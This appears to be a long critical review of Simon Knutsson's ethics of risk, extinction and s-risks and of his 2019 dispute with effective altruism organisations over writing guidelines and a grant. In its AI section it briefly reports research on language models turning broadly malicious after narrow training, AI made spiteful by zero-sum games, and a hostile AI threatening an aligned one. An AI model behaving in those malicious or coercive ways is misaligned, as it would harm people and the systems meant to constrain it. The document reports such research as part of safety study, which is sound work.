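Knutsson starts from the claim that imposing a risk on others needs justification. Someone who stores explosives carelessly in a block of flats does something wrong even if the explosives never go off. A risk is not justified just because other people stand to gain more than the victims stand to lose. Knutsson thinks a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, if the people exposed to it have not consented, and if someone else gets the benefit, especially if that person also makes the decision. A hermit who swims for pleasure and might drown endangers only himself, which is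 much easier to accept than risking someone else's life to make a fortune.

It is worse still to impose a risk of great harm for a pure benefit, meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. In Knutsson's example, it seems right to rush an injured person to hospital to prevent chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but wrong to drive the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

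The comparison supports his principle, but preventing chronic pain may also be a larger benefit than intensifying a pleasure, and then a traditional utilitarian would reach the same verdicts. People also drive to concerts and parties at some risk to pedestrians, and few object. Knutsson can answer that such outings relieve boredom and loneliness, so they are not pure benefits. But if so, pure benefits are rare in everyday life, and we have few familiar cases on which to test the principle. One of the few candidates he gives is the happiness of a newly created individual, but people disagree about whether that happiness can justify risks to others.

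### Illness, empty planets and extinction

Knutsson calls a disaster for one individual, such as a serious illness, a personal disaster. He uses preventing such disasters as a reference point and asks whether anything else is more important. Many ways of preventing them create little risk, especially if the individual would exist anyway. His examples include sparing an older person chronic joint pain and curing painful but non-lethal diseases in wild animals. Saving a life is more complicated, because the survivor may buy animal products or have descendants who suffer. Knutsson doesn't conclude that we should let people die, and he treats death as a possible personal disaster.

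Because of his doubts about positive value, Knutsson does not think it would be a disaster if a planet stayed lifeless. But he also argues, without relying on those doubts, that even people who want a vast, happy future should be careful about how they pursue it. Large-scale space settlement, for example, would take resources from those who are badly off now and could endanger people alive today. It could also lead to worse suffering than is now possible, and on a much larger scale. The future victims cannot consent, and the happiness meant to justify the risk would be a pure benefit.

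The happiness in a good far future would not go to the victims of a terrible one, because the two futures would be so different that different individuals would live in them. A patient who agrees to a risky operation may be cured by it, but the victims of the terrible future would never have had a chance of the happy lives. Knutsson therefore sees the gamble as imposing a risk of extreme harm on some individuals for the benefit of others. He finds it no better to take the risk for something impersonal, such as scientific progress or a flourishing civilisation, and compares this to accepting misery and death among innocent people for national glory.

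This is probably the strongest part of his case, because it works even if happiness has positive value. But it applies to many decisions, since almost any large policy changes who will be born, and some of those people will suffer terribly while others live well. Knutsson can accept this if he claims only that such risks need justification. But he goes further and concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This would normally rule out a measure that greatly reduced the chance of extinction but very slightly increased that risk. His premises make such a measure harder to justify, but they do not show that its benefits could almost never be large enough.

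Knutsson divides the badness of extinction into three parts. The first is the deaths and suffering, which are personal disasters that we should treat much like those in any other mass death. The second is the absence of future happy people, which is the uncreated value he discusses earlier. The third is the loss of things like a species, a culture or human knowledge. He doubts that these have value for their own sake, and thinks that even if they do, we would have to weigh them against extreme suffering. He also sees something selfish in a group trying to ensure its own survival if this puts future beings at greater risk.

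### The loss of a good future

Suppose one catastrophe kills nearly everyone but the survivors rebuild, while another kills everyone. On Knutsson's account, the second is worse mainly because more people die. His opponents think it is far worse, because it also prevents everything good that people might have done and enjoyed for millions of years. *The basic case for better futures* captures this thought in a simple model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, multiplied by how good the future would be if we avoid it. If we are certain to go extinct, the result is close to zero however good the future could have been.

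Knutsson can answer that nothing of positive value would be lost, but that again depends on his view of happiness. He also argues that even if the loss would be great, we would need to justify exposing others to extreme suffering to prevent that loss. This argument is more persuasive, but it fits space settlement better than preventing extinction. Settling space creates new dangers, whereas stopping a pandemic mainly saves lives, and later generations make their own decisions about having children. A doctor who saves a young woman does not have to justify the risk that her great-grandchildren will suffer. Knutsson says that by surviving we enable the suffering of later generations, and he acknowledges that what counts as imposing a risk is not always clear. If enabling a risk matters much less than imposing one, his principles give us only a weak reason to hold back from preventing extinction.

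The objection also assumes that the future would probably be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we appear to be largely or completely ignorant about whether it would be. If we are ignorant enough, reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction, is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. One can accept this argument without sharing Knutsson's view of happiness.

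### What people may do about extinction

In the draft *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, Knutsson (2022) asks what people may do if they think extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence, or that other things matter more than preventing extinction. He considers only moderate acts, especially ones that involve priorities and trade-offs. Such people could argue that governments should spend less on settling space and more on preventing violence. They could also help decide whether to develop a biotechnology that would reduce illness but carries some risk of extinction. The draft is not about killing people, sabotage, infiltration, forced sterilisation or replacing humans with other beings.

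Knutsson argues that it is generally permissible to publish one's opinions, hold public office or advise those who do, and he finds no good reason to make an exception for people with these views. They do not necessarily want humanity to die out, hide their opinions or neglect their duties. He accepts that someone whose job is to watch for asteroids may have no right to let one hit Earth.

Knutsson is convincing about open argument. Decisions by public officials are harder, because an official who gives little weight to extinction could expose millions of people to a risk of death they would reject. By the standards of Knutsson's 2025 paper, the official would need a strong justification, such as preventing a great deal of illness. Those standards also count against the violence he leaves out of the draft, since killing people greatly harms them without their consent. But the standards do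 not make such violence wrong in every case, because someone who killed to prevent suffering would not be acting for a pure benefit.

Lukas Gloor, who has written about what suffering-focused views imply for the long-term future, is more cautious. He thinks people with such views should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering.

### Reducing the risk of vast suffering

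S-risks are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth to date. A future could count as an s-risk even if many of its inhabitants were happy. Knutsson lists several factors that other writers think would make such outcomes more likely or more severe, including advanced technology, space settlement, conflict and malevolent people in power. He emphasises the ability to create vast numbers of new beings, because the number of victims would be fairly limited without it. He suggests that some philosophical ideas may also be risk factors, such as the idea that adding happy lives is important even if this increases extreme suffering, but he does not think it follows that anyone should suppress these ideas.

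Knutsson expects critics of reducing s-risks to object mainly that something else is more urgent, since reducing s-risks does not endanger anyone for a pure benefit. Many people and animals are suffering now, and helping them may do little to reduce s-risks. Knutsson does not accept this as a moral objection to a strong focus on s-risks, but he thinks we should also devote significant resources to present suffering, so he looks for measures that help with both.

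The first measure he discusses is moral improvement, through social change or perhaps biological enhancement. He would like people to be less sadistic, vengeful and tribal, and more compassionate, fair-minded and cautious. More unusually, he recommends contentment, since people who think there are enough people already, and that a planet without sentient beings is fine as it is, may feel less drive to create more beings. Someone who wants a vast, happy future would not regard that as moral improvement. Knutsson also recommends concern for all sentient beings, but in a footnote he cites an essay in which Vinding argues that wider moral concern might increase future suffering.

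The second measure is preventing the most dangerous conflicts, such as an escalating war between powers with advanced weapons. Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future aggressors, and people who mainly want to prevent extinction could also support it. Its effect on s-risks is much less certain, because stronger defences might deter a war or escalate it, and he gives no evidence about which is more likely.

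### What this means for AI

Knutsson says little about AI in the 2025 paper. He reports that writers on s-risks have proposed safety mechanisms aimed at the worst outcomes, as well as efforts to avoid AI arms races and escalating conflicts. He does not compare methods of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or estimate when very powerful AI will arrive. The timing matters for his advice because moral improvement across a whole society is probably slow, and may come too late if AI soon shapes most of what happens.

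Measures against extinction and s-risks can also differ. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk (then called FRI), gives the example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent the AI from causing suffering beyond that point.

Gloor makes a more detailed case for alignment. He considers most efforts to prevent extinction unpromising for people who mainly want to reduce suffering, because survival makes space settlement and its risks more likely. He makes an exception for efforts to prevent extinction from AI, which, as Knutsson also pointed out, might kill us and then cause vast suffering in space. For example, Gloor says it might create suffering minds as workers or in simulations. Successful alignment could prevent most of this suffering.

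But a near miss in alignment could be worse than a complete failure. An AI built to create as many happy minds as possible might create them in conditions that make them suffer. A hostile AI might also threaten an aligned one with outcomes that humans would hate. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to such dangers, and strongly positive if they take them seriously. He favours systems that people can correct, and advises against trying to give early systems a complete set of human values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which Knutsson cites, concludes that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

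More recent work examines specific ways AI could cause vast suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on language models that become broadly malicious after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. Researchers there have also studied whether training AI on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. The center's *A case for model persona research* suggests that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both s-risks and existential risks. Spite and sadism are close to the traits Knutsson wants to reduce in people, so his emphasis on character may be more relevant to AI than his few remarks on the subject suggest.

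The center's other main project is about bargaining. Two AI systems might agree in advance that, if negotiations fail, they will settle their dispute in a less destructive way that favours neither. Such an agreement is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers these changes an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, because they can make conflict less destructive without shifting bargaining power. But AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such changes.

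The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying how its own interventions could backfire. This complicates Knutsson's expectation that irresponsible risk-taking will not be a main objection to reducing s-risks. If a well-meant change to an AI system could make a terrible outcome more likely, the people making it would be imposing a risk of extreme suffering on others, and by his standards they would have to justify that risk.

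People may also doubt that anyone can do much about s-risks at present. *Facing Up to the Worst*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, where Knutsson works part-time, accepts that people may legitimately conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too hard to influence to be a top priority. Someone who reaches that conclusion could still follow much of Knutsson's advice by helping those who are suffering now in ways that put few others at risk.

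## Knutsson's criticism of effective altruism, and the replies

In October 2019, a few months after leaving FRI, Knutsson (2019) published *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, a long essay last updated in 2022. He accuses leading people in effective altruism of promoting their own moral views in one-sided ways, partly behind the scenes. His main example is two sets of guidelines, unpublished at the time, on how to write about the long-term future. He received them in the same month that a large funder awarded $1 million to FRI's parent organisation, and he suspects that the money helped to keep pessimistic ideas about ethics out of public debate. Both sets of guidelines and the funder's stated reasons for the grant are now public, so readers can check some of his account. The rest depends on private conversations and on his judgement of other people's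 motives.

### The events of 2019

FRI was run by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In March 2019 Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus drafted guidelines, on behalf of the two organisations, for people who write about the long-term future and give priority to suffering. Nick Beckstead responded with a matching set for people who mainly want humanity to survive and flourish. Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He had argued in his dissertation that the future has astronomically great expected value if humanity may survive for millions of years.

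Torges, one of EAF's two directors, sent Knutsson both documents on 18 July. Knutsson quotes him as calling them a "coordinated effort" in the message. Torges also wrote that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but that more widely read texts would take EAF's perspective into account. For example, EAF had already commented on a forthcoming book by Ord. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, dates the $1 million award to the same month. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant.

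On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had just accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges did not pursue it. Three days later Knutsson, who had criticised the arrangement, proposed that FRI remove him from its website, and his affiliation ended. In September Vollmer told Knutsson he had spoken with the person who was about to post a question about replacement on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

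Knutsson accepts that people may suggest improvements to a paper at any stage, and someone else had also proposed a late change to this one. He objects here because the suggestion came from a director whose organisation had just reached an understanding with Beckstead, and the paper challenges moral views like Beckstead's. His unease is reasonable, although the paper came out the next month under its old title. Any effect on other writers would be harder to see, because nobody can count the articles they decided not to write.

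### What the two documents ask of writers

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, justify their advice mainly by the risk of violence. They think people are particularly likely to do harm if they hold three beliefs together:

- The future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- One should always maximise expected value from one's own point of view, whatever common sense or other people say.
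- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might try to cause extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it. EAF already discouraged the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so it also wanted to reduce advocacy for the first.

Vollmer and colleagues recommend writing about ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They say authors who still want to discuss the underlying questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own positions and, where appropriate, add that many effective altruists accept those arguments. They also advise authors to reconsider publishing any text that centrally presents destroying the world as an option, and they link to Knutsson's paper there, apparently as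 an example. The advice covers scholarly publications, blogs, talks and social media, but it allows authors to circulate riskier material privately among researchers.

The worry about violence makes sense, even though Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific case of wrongful aggression. But the first belief may be true, and people deciding whether to work on preventing extinction have reason to hear the case for it. Vollmer and colleagues do not ask anyone to lie, and they want writers to choose honesty when it conflicts with cooperation. This safeguard is limited because much of their advice is about what to leave out, which writers can do without lying.

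In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asks writers on the other side to acknowledge that humanity could avoid extinction and still have a future that contains great suffering, for instance because of conflict between AI systems. (Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future should be a key priority.) He also asks them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that the existence of many flourishing future generations is highly valuable, or that future lives will be good on average. He suggests that they mention ways to prevent astronomical harms when the audience is receptive. He put this last request in bold because it mattered especially to EAF.

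Both documents recommend articles on moral uncertainty and cooperation, and both reject violence in nearly identical words. Beckstead tells writers to put promoting the truth first if his advice conflicts with it, and he does not want them to cite work they think undeserving. Five organisations, including CEA and Open Philanthropy, endorsed his guidelines. So did four individuals, including the Oxford philosophers Ord, Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill.

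Knutsson suspects that EAF's original wording was stronger. He has only a version from 10 September, after he had complained, and EAF would not give him the one he saw in July. In its September summary, EAF told writers to focus on practical measures against s-risks and not on how bad the future might be, but by 2021 it had softened the public version to ask only that they consider doing so.

### Whether the grant paid for silence

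Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. He understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded, and he says someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. He therefore asks whether the grant served partly to silence certain pessimistic views.

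The public documents do connect the grant with how EAF communicated. Open Philanthropy writes on its grant page that it had been ambivalent about EAF, because speculative work focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A "major purpose" of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasize goals that different value systems share more than they had before. Vollmer and colleagues list "increased access to large donors" among the benefits they expected from good communication norms. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

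None of this shows that the grant was conditional on the guidelines, or that anyone wanted to suppress an idea because it competed with their own. Open Philanthropy stated its general aim openly, and a funder may prefer grantees who cooperate with people of other views. Still, paying a group to emphasise common ground will tend to reduce its advocacy of unpopular views, so Knutsson's concern about the effect on debate does not depend on his suspicions about the funder's motives.

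Knutsson gives two reasons for doubting that fear of violence was the whole motive. The first is that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom have done a lot to promote consequentialist views, which can also imply that killing is right, even killing everyone in order to replace them. Knutsson therefore does not find it credible that they worry so much about talk of ethics leading to killings, and thinks they are more likely to fear killings that would prevent a vast and valuable future. The second reason is that the grant, if Beckstead had power over it, was an opportunity for him to spread his own ethical views and hold back competing ones, and that Beckstead and others may have exaggerated the danger to do so.

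The first reason has some force, given the parallel Knutsson draws in his paper. But Beckstead also applies the worry to his own side. He warns that discussing matters of cosmic importance in consequentialist terms can lead to harmful acts, and asks writers on existential risk to counter this. People who think extinction would be the greatest possible disaster can also sincerely fear writing that might encourage it. If they fear replacement less, their values affect what they worry about, but the worry need not be a pretext. The second reason identifies a real conflict of interest, which justifies asking questions but does not show that Beckstead abused his position.

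EAF also had its own reasons. Its staff shared Knutsson's concern for suffering, and they thought attempts to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire and plausibly increase suffering. Such attempts would also have ruined their reputation and shut them out of work on AI alignment. They considered many of the recommendations worth following even if nobody reciprocated. Knutsson does not ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI, and believes Torges wants to help those who suffer.

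Knutsson (2019) reports that he emailed Open Philanthropy on 31 October to ask whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines, and whether Beckstead had tried to influence the guidelines as part of his job. A communications officer replied that the organisation had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson then asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever privately required or encouraged a grantee not to endorse the idea that the future will be bad overall, and he got the same answer. He put similar questions to Torges, who said that he could not share further information and later that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson (2019) summarises these replies because he had no permission to quote them.

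The refusals do not show that the grant had hidden conditions. But Open Philanthropy called openness one of its core values, and it could have answered the most serious question with a yes or no.

EAF's own documents describe some of Beckstead's involvement. EAF later wrote that it had worked with him on the guidelines, and its document includes a list he wrote of examples of wrongful violence. It also suggests his dissertation as one source of opposing views, along with texts by several people who endorsed his guidelines. Knutsson asked whether Beckstead had wanted this, and Torges did not say.

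### Whether the bargain was lopsided

EAF presented the guidelines as cooperation between people with different values. Until 2018, it wrote, people working on s-risks and people working on existential risks had collaborated little, and its research had received less attention as a result. It expected Beckstead's guidelines to bring outside experts to its workshops and give s-risks more space in popular material. It also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically, since its failure to do so had left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full guidelines sooner. EAF decided to publish them in December 2019. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, it was at one point waiting to hear whether Beckstead's supporters also wanted to publish his.

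Under EAF's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter welcomed Beckstead's guidelines but asked whether the trade was fair. The commenter argued that people who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to care about futures full of suffering, so mentioning such futures is easy for them, whereas suffering-focused writers were supposed to cite arguments against their own moral views. Vollmer replied that people are asked in both documents to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side. He added that balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter still saw a difference but allowed that the arrangement might be fair.

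I think the bargain was lopsided on moral ideas, because Beckstead asks writers to flag contested assumptions but not to present the best case for giving suffering priority. It was less lopsided in practical terms, since EAF gained attention and support for research on s-risks. As the commenter pointed out, the bargain could be a large gain for someone who mainly wants more work on s-risks, and a loss for someone who thinks it important to promote suffering-focused ethics.

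Knutsson had another reason to object, because the guidelines also addressed university researchers who had not agreed to any bargain. Vollmer and colleagues said they did not claim to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views, but they hoped the whole community would coordinate around their advice. Academics had particular reason to hesitate. Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines because of his university position, and compared this to the reservations of GPI, a research institute at Oxford.

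The commenter also asked whether the guidelines would discourage people from arguing, honestly and civilly, that other things matter more than preventing extinction. Vollmer said this seemed fine, but he was more hesitant about advocacy of voluntary extinction, which he thought might inspire riskier material, depending on how it was framed. In 2021 the commenter still thought the guidelines biased discussion against the idea that extinction could be good, but was not sure they were bad overall.

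EAF had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020. By then its work on s-risks had moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which postponed the reassessment by a few months, according to the center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff, the center extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review for that year. It then depended mainly on another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which suggests that Open Philanthropy's money was not its only reason for keeping the guidelines.

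### Syllabi, citations and the reception of the essay

Knutsson sees the guidelines as part of an older pattern in which a small group of philosophers recommend one another's work and leave out their opponents'. One of his examples is a syllabus that CEA compiled for university lecturers, whose module on the far future and existential risk lists seven texts. Three are by people who were CEA trustees when he wrote (Beckstead, Hilary Greaves and Ord), slightly fewer than the "half" he reports, and two more are by Bostrom. None is by a pessimist such as Benatar or Wolf.

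Knutsson's criticism seems fair, because the list would give students several arguments for protecting the far future and no text arguing that it might be bad. Still, seven texts cannot cover everything, and, as he acknowledges, Greaves's contribution is a survey of population ethics that does not defend a particular view. Knutsson makes a similar complaint about a 2017 report on existential risk from a CEA project. The report acknowledges reasonable disagreement about the ethics, but the only work it cites at that point is Beckstead's dissertation, which defends the view in question.

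Readers discussed the essay in a forum thread, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*. Peter Hurford, one of its harshest critics, called the concerns petty and thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also considered it standard for people to fill a syllabus with their own and their allies' texts. An anonymous academic disagreed and said the norm is to represent fairly both the views one supports and those one rejects. Someone else replied that academic standards do not apply to CEA's syllabus or to Ord's essay on negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson also criticises as one-sided. This argument is more convincing for Ord's informal essay than for a syllabus written for professors. A commenter sympathetic to negative utilitarianism thought Ord had failed to engage with good arguments for the theory, but did not consider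 his essay dishonest.

Knutsson also makes two personal charges, which he considers less important. The first is that Bostrom's CV misleadingly claims a Swedish record for undergraduate performance. Bostrom explained that he inferred this from asking other ambitious students about their course loads. The second is that Pablo Stafforini ghostwrote for MacAskill. Stafforini says he ghostwrote only website text and some private correspondence, and Knutsson apologised for first writing that Stafforini had written part of MacAskill's book.

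Hurford's most serious complaint was that Knutsson had hardly tried to verify his claims or give the people he accused a chance to reply. Knutsson answered that he was worried about his safety, lacked the time, and did not think he could take their replies at face value, but he called the objection that one should do such work properly or not at all a fair one. After publishing the essay, he wrote to Bostrom, Open Philanthropy and EAF and added what he learned to it. Another commenter thought a better-researched piece a third as long could have been valuable. In 2021 a reader who had found the essay very unconvincing granted on reflection that it contained some evidence of bias against suffering-focused views, but still thought Knutsson overstated it.
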